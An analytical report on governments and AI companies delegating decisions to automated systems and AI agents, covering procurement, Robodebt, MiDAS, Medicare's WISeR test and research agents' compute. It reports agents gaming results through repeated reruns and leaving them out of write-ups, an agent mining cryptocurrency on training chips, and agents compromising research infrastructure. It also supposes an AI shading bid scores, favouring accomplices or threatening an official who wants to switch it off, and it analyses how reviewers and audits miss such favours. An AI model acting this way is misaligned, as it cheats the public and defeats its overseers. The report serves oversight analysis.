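| Decision | What AI systems do now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Check purchase requests against company policy | Decide what the organisation needs |
| Specification | Help with market research and requirements at NASA | Settle the requirements |
| Supplier | Invite companies to bid; review a proposal in a test | Award public contracts |
| Price and terms | Close routine deals for Walmart | Set the limits; approve final agreements at Maersk |
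| Acceptance | Compare invoices with delivery records | Judge whether the goods are good enough |
| Payment | Prepare payments | Release most payments to suppliers |

If Albania builds the system Rama describes, software would draft specifications, evaluate bids and monitor contracts. The main decision left to people would be whether the commission signs each award.

### How a bid scorer can steer awards

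An official who signs a contract award may rely on an AI system's marks. Suppose a ministry buying road signs gives each bid up to 60 points for price and 40 for quality. A fixed formula calculates the price points by multiplying 60 by the lowest price offered and dividing by the bidder's price. An AI system reads the bids and marks their quality, but it cannot award the contract.

| Bidder | Price | Price points | Fair quality mark | Fair total | Shaded quality mark | Shaded total |
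|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1.00 million | 60.0 | 28 | 88.0 | 27 | 87.0 |
| B | €1.04 million | 57.7 | 29 | 86.7 | 30 | 87.7 |
| C | €1.10 million | 54.5 | 30 | 84.5 | 30 | 84.5 |

A would win with fair marks, but the AI takes one point from A and gives one to B, so B wins. Two honest experts could easily differ by a point on a 40-point scale. The official sees B at the top of the list, reads its bid, finds it competent and reasonably priced, and signs, so the ministry pays €40,000 more than it should have.

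Suppose B bids in 100 similar tenders a year and would come a close second in 20 of them if marked fairly. By skewing the marks slightly in those 20, the AI can direct about €20.8 million to B, costing the public an extra €0.8 million, even though an official signs every award.

An auditor could ask a human panel to mark B's bids again without seeing the AI's marks. Assume that the panel's mark for a bid would typically be about two points above or below an unbiased AI's (a standard deviation of two). Across all 100 bids, the AI's favouritism raises B's average mark by 0.2 points, about as much as chance alone would change it. Across only the 20 close tenders, the average gap is one point, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 2.5 per cent of the time. That is suspicious, but the same test on 200 honest suppliers would be expected to produce about five such gaps.

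A compliance reviewer like the one in the American test could favor one bidder without scoring the bids. It might list three missing documents in A's bid and overlook that the same three are missing from B's. This is easier to prove than biased scoring, because a document is either there or not, but someone has to check both bids.

As with other steering, proving a pattern in the scores would not establish what caused it. An engineer who added a sentence to the scoring instructions could produce the same scores as a misaligned model. If the government kept every version of the instructions, an investigator could find the added sentence. If the preference were inside the model, the instructions would be unchanged, so the investigator would have to test the model, for example by giving it the same bids with the companies' names swapped.

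## Government spending, benefits and tax decisions made by machines

Governments also decide who receives money, through benefits and public health insurance, and who must pay it, through taxes and debts. As with purchasing, a computer system that makes these decisions doesn't need a bank account. If it approves a claim, the treasury pays, and if it finds that somebody was overpaid, that person owes the state money.

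If a benefits office pays 100,000 people $800 a month, an AI system that decides who qualifies directs $960 million a year. It has much less freedom than that figure suggests, because the law determines who is entitled to the money. But if it approved false claims from 50 accomplices, it would divert $480,000 a year to them. It could also decide doubtful cases in favour of people useful to it. In principle, it could even threaten people with debts, for example an official who wanted to switch it off.

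The system's power depends on what happens when nobody intervenes. If nothing happens until an official acts on its output, the system recommends. If its output takes effect unless somebody objects, it decides by default, and if nobody can change the result, it decides finally. People could appeal in all the cases below, but a default decision becomes final in practice if the person affected never hears of it or misses the deadline.

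### How Robodebt calculated debts

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover benefits from people suspected of under-reporting their earnings. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, but the scheme checked those reports against annual income from tax records. Its arithmetic was faulty because it assumed that each person's income was spread evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, describes the procedure, drawing on a royal commission's findings.

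Suppose a student earns nothing for 13 fortnights and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. She then leaves the benefit and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight.

1. The department takes her annual income of A$26,000 from tax records.
2. It divides that by 26, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight.
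3. It compares this with the zero she reported while studying, and infers that she hid A$1,000 in each of those fortnights.
4. It invites her to prove otherwise.
5. If she does not, it recalculates her benefit. With earnings of A$1,000 she would have been due only A$75 a fortnight, so it demands the other A$425 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,525.

The student told the truth and owes nothing, and her case would not have been unusual. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the royal commission, noted in Austaxpolicy that averaging was particularly unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. He recalled in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that when he warned about the method in 2017, he thought the government could not possibly be using it.

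Robodebt treated people as owing a debt unless they proved otherwise. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips that were several years old. Others could not respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

The government could then collect the money through deductions from current benefits, repayment arrangements, debt collectors and the seizure of tax refunds, according to an overview reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

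### Why warnings did not stop it

Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official in the department developing the scheme had intentionally misled officers of another department while the proposal was being prepared.

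By the end of 2016 the scheme was facing heavy public criticism. The department paused it in January 2017 to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined it. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. The commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, so the Ombudsman's conclusion was based on false information. The commission did not refer either official for prosecution, because key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal trial.

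The Robodebt scheme continued even though tribunals ruled against income averaging in numerous individual cases. The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) suggest why. The Commission called for a system to bring legally significant tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention, and for the publication of important first-instance social security decisions. Without these, a person could win her own case while the department kept sending the same demand to other people.

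In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. The Federal Court also ruled against the scheme that year. In November, about five years after the first legal warning and nearly three years after the public outcry, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action, for A$1.2 billion according to The New Daily, and reduced the debts to zero.

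Knight Capital, by contrast, stopped its faulty trading software in 45 minutes. Knight was losing its own money, whereas Robodebt's errors brought in money for the government, and the people who paid had little power to object. The department would probably have acted sooner if the same software had overpaid people by A$1.73 billion.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency ran the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which accused people of fraud. It flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The system cost $47 million and ran for nearly two years without active human oversight. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to a data import fault, which meant that MiDAS often accused people based on incomplete information.

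Michigan reviewed some of the fraud cases its computer system had decided and found that 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The state auditor separately found that only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so that figure may exaggerate the overall error rate. Estimates of the number of people wrongly accused range from at least 20,000 to Bridge Michigan's 40,000.

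The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal before the default decisions against them became final.

The state agreed to sweeping reforms in 2017, but replacing the software took much longer. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract for a new system that would take two years to launch. In December 2023, a decade after MiDAS began making accusations, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) still described the old technology as due for replacement.

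Robodebt and MiDAS were simple rule-based systems, and Robodebt's central step was a division by 26. The two cases are evidence of how slowly a state can take authority back, even from software that can't notice criticism or try to avoid being switched off. They are not evidence that AI systems misuse authority, because neither system had aims of its own. A misaligned AI might not need to defend itself if its decisions saved an agency money, because some officials would have their own reasons to defend it.

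### Medicare's test of AI-assisted approval

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has begun to delegate payment decisions to companies that use AI. Under traditional Medicare, doctors usually treat a patient first and bill afterwards. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs it, began a test called WISeR in six states. The test covers services that CMS considers vulnerable to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators.

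A doctor can ask for approval in advance, either from the private company assigned to the state or through the contractor that normally pays Medicare bills. She can also treat the patient without asking, and the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it. Either way, the payment contractor must follow the company's decision. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Notice* (2026) concluded that this "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies, and that the government should have submitted the plan to Congress before it took effect.

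CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) requires a human clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal, so the software can only recommend refusals. The document does not require anyone to review approvals. A doctor whose request is refused can resubmit it as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with another clinician. She can also treat the patient anyway, bill Medicare, and appeal when it refuses to pay.

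The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves, which gives them a reason to refuse requests. A poor quality score cuts their pay by only 5 to 10 per cent, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. If a company keeps 10 per cent of savings and each refused procedure would have cost $2,000, refusing 10,000 requests earns it $2 million. If it carelessly refused another 2,000 and took the full 10 per cent cut, it would earn $2.16 million. Companies lose their payment for refusals that doctors or patients reverse on appeal, so in this example the careless refusals would no longer raise the company's earnings once appeals had reversed about 900 refusals.

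EFF found that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Private insurers in several types of plan refused 12 to 18 per cent of standard requests last year, according to an analysis by the health research group KFF reported in 1310 WIBA's *Insurer Denials Rise In Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, And Obamacare Plans* (2026). CMS chose services for WISeR because it thought many of them were wasteful, so the comparison is rough. A high refusal rate could mean that CMS chose well or that the companies are refusing too much.

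CMS supervised the companies actively early on. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although its limit was three days. CMS questioned Virtix about its pattern of refusals and warned Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, that it would withhold payment if the company missed further deadlines. The companies that replied mostly blamed the rushed start.

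The test seems to have reduced treatment. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett in JAMA. In the first half of 2026, steroid injections fell by 7 per cent in the six states and rose by 14 per cent elsewhere. Other targeted services fell by 22 per cent in the six states and by 4 per cent elsewhere. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant difference, which suggests that the approval requirement caused the drop. The effect faded in the second quarter, and the researchers could not tell whether the avoided procedures would have been wasteful. The comparison also does not separate the effect of AI from the effect of requiring approval at all.

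### Whether human reviewers change outcomes

Reviewers changed most of the MiDAS decisions they examined, but many cases never reached them, and those that did came after the damage was done. If a system wrongly accuses 1,000 people and only 100 appeal, 900 errors remain even if reviewers overturn every case they see. In Australia, tribunals corrected individual debts but did not stop the scheme, and the Ombudsman's review helped it to resume.

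WISeR's reviewers work before a refusal takes effect, which should protect patients better, but it is not clear how often they disagree with the software. EFF points to research finding that AI recommendations often influence human decisions. CMS's measures for judging the companies include processing times, approvals and refusals, the outcomes of resubmissions and appeals, and audits of whether decisions follow Medicare's criteria. These can reveal bad decisions, but if the software was good, a company could do well on all of them even if its clinicians signed whatever the software proposed. Those clinicians would offer little protection if the software later became worse or began to favour somebody.

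Knowing how many clinicians the companies employed to review refusals would help estimate how carefully the clinicians read them. At ten minutes each, reviewing 20,000 refusals takes about 3,300 hours, or six to seven full-time clinicians over three months. At two minutes each, it takes fewer than two clinicians. A better test would be to insert some requests with deliberately wrong decisions and count how many the clinicians caught.

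### Decisions that nobody contests

Human review of refusals protects patients, but a misaligned AI trying to send money to an accomplice would need approvals, which nobody has to review under WISeR. A clinic that receives an approval has no reason to complain. Shortly before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until its software was fully working, because the agency had refused to delay the start. An accomplice would still have to be a Medicare provider billing for covered services, and CMS audits decisions. The companies also earn nothing from approvals, so they have a reason to notice if their software approves too many requests.

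CMS has considered exempting providers from the approval process once they reach a 90 per cent approval rate. Under such a rule, software that was slightly lenient towards one clinic could lift it over the threshold, and the clinic would then face much less scrutiny even if the software stopped being lenient.

Tax audits have the same weakness. Suppose a tax office can audit 1,000 of the 100,000 returns it receives, and it picks the 1,000 that an AI system ranks highest. The system only recommends audits, but its ranking is in effect the final decision for the 99,000 returns that nobody examines. A taxpayer who is audited can dispute the auditor's findings. If the system moved a company from 900th place to 1,100th, however, the company would escape an audit and nobody would have a decision to appeal.

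The tax office could instead choose 50 of its audits at random. If the system were shielding 2,000 returns, the random audits would be expected to include one of them, but they would have only a 1 in 2,000 chance of catching a favour to a single company. Random checks can therefore help detect widespread bias, but they would almost always miss a few well-chosen favours. To find those, the agency would have to examine how the ranking treated particular taxpayers, much as an investigator might swap the names on two bids.

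### The United Arab Emirates' plan for AI agents

In April 2026 the UAE announced the most ambitious government plan for AI agents so far. It aims to move half of government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government will assess ministers and agency heads partly on how quickly they adopt the technology, so they are under pressure to delegate even without commercial rivals.

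In May the cabinet approved a first list of federal services for conversion, in four categories covering citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. It also assigned roles to each ministry and launched training for 80,000 employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. In Dubai Protocol's account of a 12 May review, *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026), the minister in charge said his team had begun by identifying the requirements for reaching 50 per cent. These steps are preparation, and none of the announcements names a benefit, fine or payment that an AI agent already decides.

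The target is also hard to interpret. A government that offers 100 services could reach 50 per cent by automating certificates and licence renewals, without delegating any spending, while a single pension service might involve more money than all the others together. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of a UAE finance company, told Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50 per cent is achievable if it includes services that AI only assists. He added that fully autonomous decisions in complex areas remain constrained. In the same article, an analyst at the research firm IDC expected other Gulf states to feel compelled to match the plan. If they do, competition will spread delegation to other governments before anyone knows whether the UAE's version works.

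### The five questions applied to benefits and debts

WISeR involves little money by Medicare's standards. KFF expected a small effect in the first year because the selected services make up a small share of spending on outpatient and doctors' services, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*. Most of the spending on these services is for skin substitutes, whose costs have grown mainly because of higher prices, which an approval requirement does not directly affect. But the programme could grow. A planning document obtained by EFF shows that officials were considering adding cancer treatment and air ambulances in June 2025, before the test had begun and before they had any results to justify expanding it.

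What a system decides matters more than how sophisticated it is. Robodebt simply divided annual income by 26, but it did more harm than many capable AI models could do by only drafting letters, because it set debts that stood unless somebody disproved them.

A benefit has a narrow purpose because a statute says who qualifies. Robodebt broke those statutory limits on a huge scale, although no one intended to divert anything. Medicare also publishes its coverage criteria, but deciding whether a particular patient needs an injection takes some judgement, which leaves room to steer the decision.

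An agency can withdraw authority from a contractor faster than a legislature can end a programme. CMS can cut the pay of a company in the WISeR test or remove the company from it (DLA Piper, 2026). In June, a House committee approved a ban on funding the test, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the test. Opponents will have another chance when the current funding law expires on 11 December 2026. Without a change, the test will run until the end of 2031.

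Records exist, but the people affected often cannot see the important parts. Each WISeR company uses its own proprietary algorithm, and both CMS and an executive at one of the companies declined to explain how that company's works, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics*. The Robodebt commission recommended that agencies tell people in plain language when they automate decisions, give them a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms. It also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. Opening the rules would have exposed Robodebt quickly, since anyone who saw the division by 26 could have worked out what it would do to a student, but a language model has no comparable line of code to inspect.

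## Computing power given to AI agents inside AI companies

An AI agent can use computing power directly, whereas it has to spend diverted money on something, which may make a seller or a bank suspicious. With enough chips, it can run more copies of itself, experiment on ways to improve its abilities, or train a successor. In many threat models where AI systems accumulate resources, compute is therefore the most important of them. In Karnofsky's, for example, hundreds of millions of copies of an AI system run on the hardware that trained the original.

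Research agents at AI companies have used rapidly growing amounts of compute during 2026. The companies have an unusually strong incentive to delegate to these agents because better research agents may help build better models. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that the first company to automate AI research stands to gain a decisive advantage, which gives every company a reason to take people out of the process.

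### Two kinds of compute budget

A company needs chips to run an agent, because the agent's model has to process text whenever the agent reads a file or writes a line of code. This computing power comes out of the agent's running budget. The agent may also start programs on other chips, for example to train and test a small model, and these come out of an experiment budget. An agent might use $5 of its running budget to plan a test that keeps 64 chips busy for six hours. The test would use 384 chip-hours, which would cost $768 at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

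A misaligned AI could misuse either budget. A large running budget lets an agent think for longer or start other agents, but these normally run on the company's own service, which can log what they read and write. An experiment budget gives an agent chips on which to run code it has written, so it is closer to what the threat models require. An agent called ROME, for example, used chips meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. An agent could also bias its experiments toward a result it prefers. If it preferred one of two training methods, it could use 30 runs to tune that method and only three to tune the other, and each run would look legitimate in the log.

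### OpenAI's account of its research agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, reports how much the company's researchers use coding agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of model time a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The median researcher had made only modest use of agents at the start of the year. OpenAI calculated these values from its API prices, which are what outside customers pay to use its models. Mink points out in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that the figures don't show what OpenAI itself pays to run the models.

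OpenAI also measured agent runtime and found that its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, published by eWeek, calculates this as 24.8 hours of runtime. The figure includes agents that other agents started. Before June, total agent runtime had been lower than total human labour. Runtime measures activity rather than achievement, so the hours an agent spends pursuing a mistake also count.

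These figures cover most but not all use of coding agents. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so the median for people who design experiments may differ.

OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. It sorted its agents' output using a list of more than sixty research tasks from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. The tasks fall into six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. In January the agents mostly wrote code. By August they were doing more of everything, with noticeable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output.

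That fraction is weak evidence of who makes decisions, because OpenAI measured it in tokens, the pieces of text a model produces. An agent may need 50,000 tokens to write a program but only ten to recommend the larger of two training runs, even though the recommendation could commit far more compute. If people make every final decision but rely on agents to tell them how the last experiment went, some of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority has passed to the agents.

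OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but its compute had also grown. Some teams have held office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had failed. Attendance has fallen because agents are good at this troubleshooting, and one team has stopped its sessions. Relying on agents saves time now, but it could leave fewer people who know how to fix the infrastructure without them.

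### Spending and success in October

OpenAI updated its figures on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that median daily use reached $2,400 in October, 62 per cent more than in September, and that use at the 90th percentile reached $23,000. The summary of Udinmwen's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) says that researchers use "up to" $23,000 a day, but a tenth of them use more, because that figure is the 90th percentile.

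Agent runtime grew more slowly than spending. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, less than double the August figure, while the median value of use roughly quadrupled. An hour of agent work therefore probably became more expensive. OpenAI says shifts to costlier models and changes in how agents behave contributed to the increase, so spending is a poor measure of how much more work researchers delegated.

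The agents also completed more tasks without help:

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers may have become better at choosing tasks that agents can do, so these figures do not measure improvement in the models alone. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

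### A test with an experiment budget

OpenAI's dollar figures describe running budgets, while a test by Epoch AI gave agents a budget for experiments and let them decide how to use it. In the test, described by Owen and Bye (2026) in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of chip that runs most AI) and no internet access. Each had to invent a new way to improve a model after its initial training and beat a strong existing method. The researchers also compared the results with those of SDPO, a recent method invented by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

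On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and part of its score came from improper reruns. After adjusting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent. The improvement also seemed to come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. If chance typically moves a score by a point, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true mean. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and the transcripts show that both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them in its own. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking,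 in which a model pursues a high score by means its developers did not intend, but they could not tell how much of it was deliberate cheating rather than confusion.

The reruns are hard to classify as diversion, since each was a permitted kind of training run on permitted chips. But the agents used part of the budget to appear successful. In a log of chip-hours, the reruns would have looked like ordinary training, and the researchers discovered the problem only because they read the transcripts and checked the results. A company that raised an agent's experiment budget based on the agent's own reports would have been rewarding the appearance of success.

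GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score, mainly by partly copying SDPO without acknowledging it, but neither model fully solved the task.

The test covers a single research problem, and both companies have since released better models. It is still useful because most evaluations of research agents use narrow tasks in which success is easy to verify, as *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out. Recent practice at OpenAI is more favourable to the agents. According to The Rundown AI, people there said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from humans, but that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

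### A rough estimate of the agents' share

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If a company with that budget had 1,000 researchers who each used $600 of compute a day through agents, 250 days a year, the agents would account for $150 million a year, or 0.3 per cent of the total.

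The median is lower than the average because a few researchers use far more than the rest. In August, 10% of them used at least $7,000 a day, and another 40% used at least $600. Even if the other half used nothing, the average would be at least $940. The same calculation for October gives at least $3,260.

| Daily use per researcher | Annual value for 1,000 researchers | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
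| $600 (August median) | $150 million | 0.3% |
| $940 (lowest possible August average) | $235 million | 0.5% |
| $2,400 (October median) | $600 million | 1.2% |
| $3,260 (lowest possible October average) | $815 million | 1.6% |

The number of researchers is an assumption, and doubling it would double every share. The comparison also sets annual values based on what customers pay for model time against the $50 billion the company itself pays for compute. If running the agents costs the company half the list price, the true shares are half as large.

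The table also leaves out experiments. If each researcher's agents ran one project the size of Epoch AI's test every week for 50 weeks, they would use 150 million GPU-hours a year. At $2 an hour, that would cost $300 million, twice the first figure in the table. The agents' control over this computing power would depend on whether they chose the experiments or only carried them out.

On these assumptions the agents use at most a few per cent of the company's compute, which is still a lot of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, at the end of 2025. One per cent of that is 17,000 chips. Each performs about 10^15 operations per second at full speed, so at Karnofsky's assumed 10^14 per copy, they could run up to 170,000 copies of a human-level system. In practice they would run fewer, because chips rarely reach full speed. An agent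 could not take all 17,000 unnoticed, but diverting even a small share would matter because it could run many copies.

### Moving chips after a safety pause

In July 2026 OpenAI had to take compute away from some of its own projects. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) links the pause to a cyberattack by OpenAI's AI on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI could still cut off access after the agents had broken through some of its defences. This is encouraging evidence that access can be revoked, though OpenAI could do so only once it knew about the problem.

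On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research systems because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the decline.

These percentages imply that, out of every 100 chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, roughly 25 were used for Astra-class models and 75 for other models before the restriction. A week later, about 10 were used for Astra-class models and 87 or 88 for other models, so total use had fallen by only two or three per cent. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers finding other uses for the chips, and that some colleagues reported doing this. The data cover only one week of reinforcement learning, so they cannot show whether the same would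 happen in a longer or wider pause.

The company had little reason to leave the chips idle. At $2 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 chips unused for two weeks would waste about $67 million. Moving them to other models is sensible if Astra is the only concern, but it achieves much less if the concern is research agents in general, since agents may be planning or running the experiments that replace the cancelled ones.

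Taking away the agents themselves would probably meet more resistance. The Rundown AI describes an OpenAI survey of 101 people in which the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher also said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's compute to keep the agents. People often exaggerate in such surveys.

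Closer supervision is less disruptive but also uses compute. Mink reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the work being monitored, though the share varies widely. Based on the highest figure in the table, that is about $160 million a year.

### What outsiders can learn about Anthropic

The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to a measure Anthropic published. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision. In one case Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken system, then asked an engineer whether to put the repair into use. The measure weights tasks by the time people would spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It does not show how much compute Claude can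 commit, since an hour of launching experiments may use far more than a week of writing.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had much better access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main estimate was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

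If METR is right, companies benefit from delegating research to AI agents, as the first premise of the argument assumes, but this does not show how many chips the agents control. METR saw internal data on training compute, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). However, METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Competition thus encourages companies both to delegate research and to keep the details private.

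Anthropic's own reports are an imperfect substitute. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version said it was plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2, and METR calculated from its figures that one indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the February report, which it thought did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected in particular to the weight Anthropic gave to a small staff survey (METR, 2026).

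METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed METR to disclose that the company had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they cannot check it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

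## Measuring and forecasting what AI agents control

Anthropic's redactions hide how many chips its agents control, and nobody publishes a figure for how much money AI agents control across the economy, or even across one industry. The available substitutes are counts of software tools, surveys, studies by AI developers, remarks by card companies and market forecasts. Most measure how much people use AI, which may be only weakly related to how much they let it spend.

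A better figure would start with the money that agents decide how to spend, and subtract the part that people check well enough to stop a bad decision:

unchecked amount = amount agents decide × (1 − share reviewed × share of bad decisions reviewers catch)

Suppose agents choose the suppliers for $10 million of a company's purchases. Staff review 80 per cent of these purchases by value and would catch half of the bad ones they review. The unchecked amount is $10 million × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5), or $6 million. A company that assumed its reviewers caught every bad purchase they reviewed would report $2 million. The same formula works for chip-hours, or for benefits that an AI system awards. The formula underestimates the unchecked amount if a misaligned agent knows which purchases staff review and misbehaves only in the others.

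No single organisation has all the data. A card network sees the amount and the seller but may not know whether a person or an agent chose the purchase. An AI developer sees its model's instruction to make a trade but may not know whether the trade happened. The company using the agent knows who approved each payment but probably hasn't tested how many bad payments its approvers would catch. All three may also have commercial reasons to keep their data private.

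### The UK AI Security Institute's count of agent tools

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, produced the most detailed public count of what agents are equipped to do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. A tool is a function that an agent can call to do something other than write text, such as read a file or send a payment. Developers often publish tools in small programs called MCP servers, named after the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to other software.

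Stein searched GitHub, where developers share code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, unpopular entries and pages that only described or listed servers left 19,388 servers, most with several tools each.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, then sorted the tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending an e-mail. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning classified samples without seeing the model's answers, and their answers matched the model's 81 per cent of the time.

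Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on two large software registries, which had data for only 3,854 of the servers. Over the 16 months, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 to 65 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a blog post about the same study, gives the starting share as 24 per cent. Neither document explains the difference. The post may use an earlier version of the data, since several of its other figures also differ slightly, but the rise is large with either starting share.

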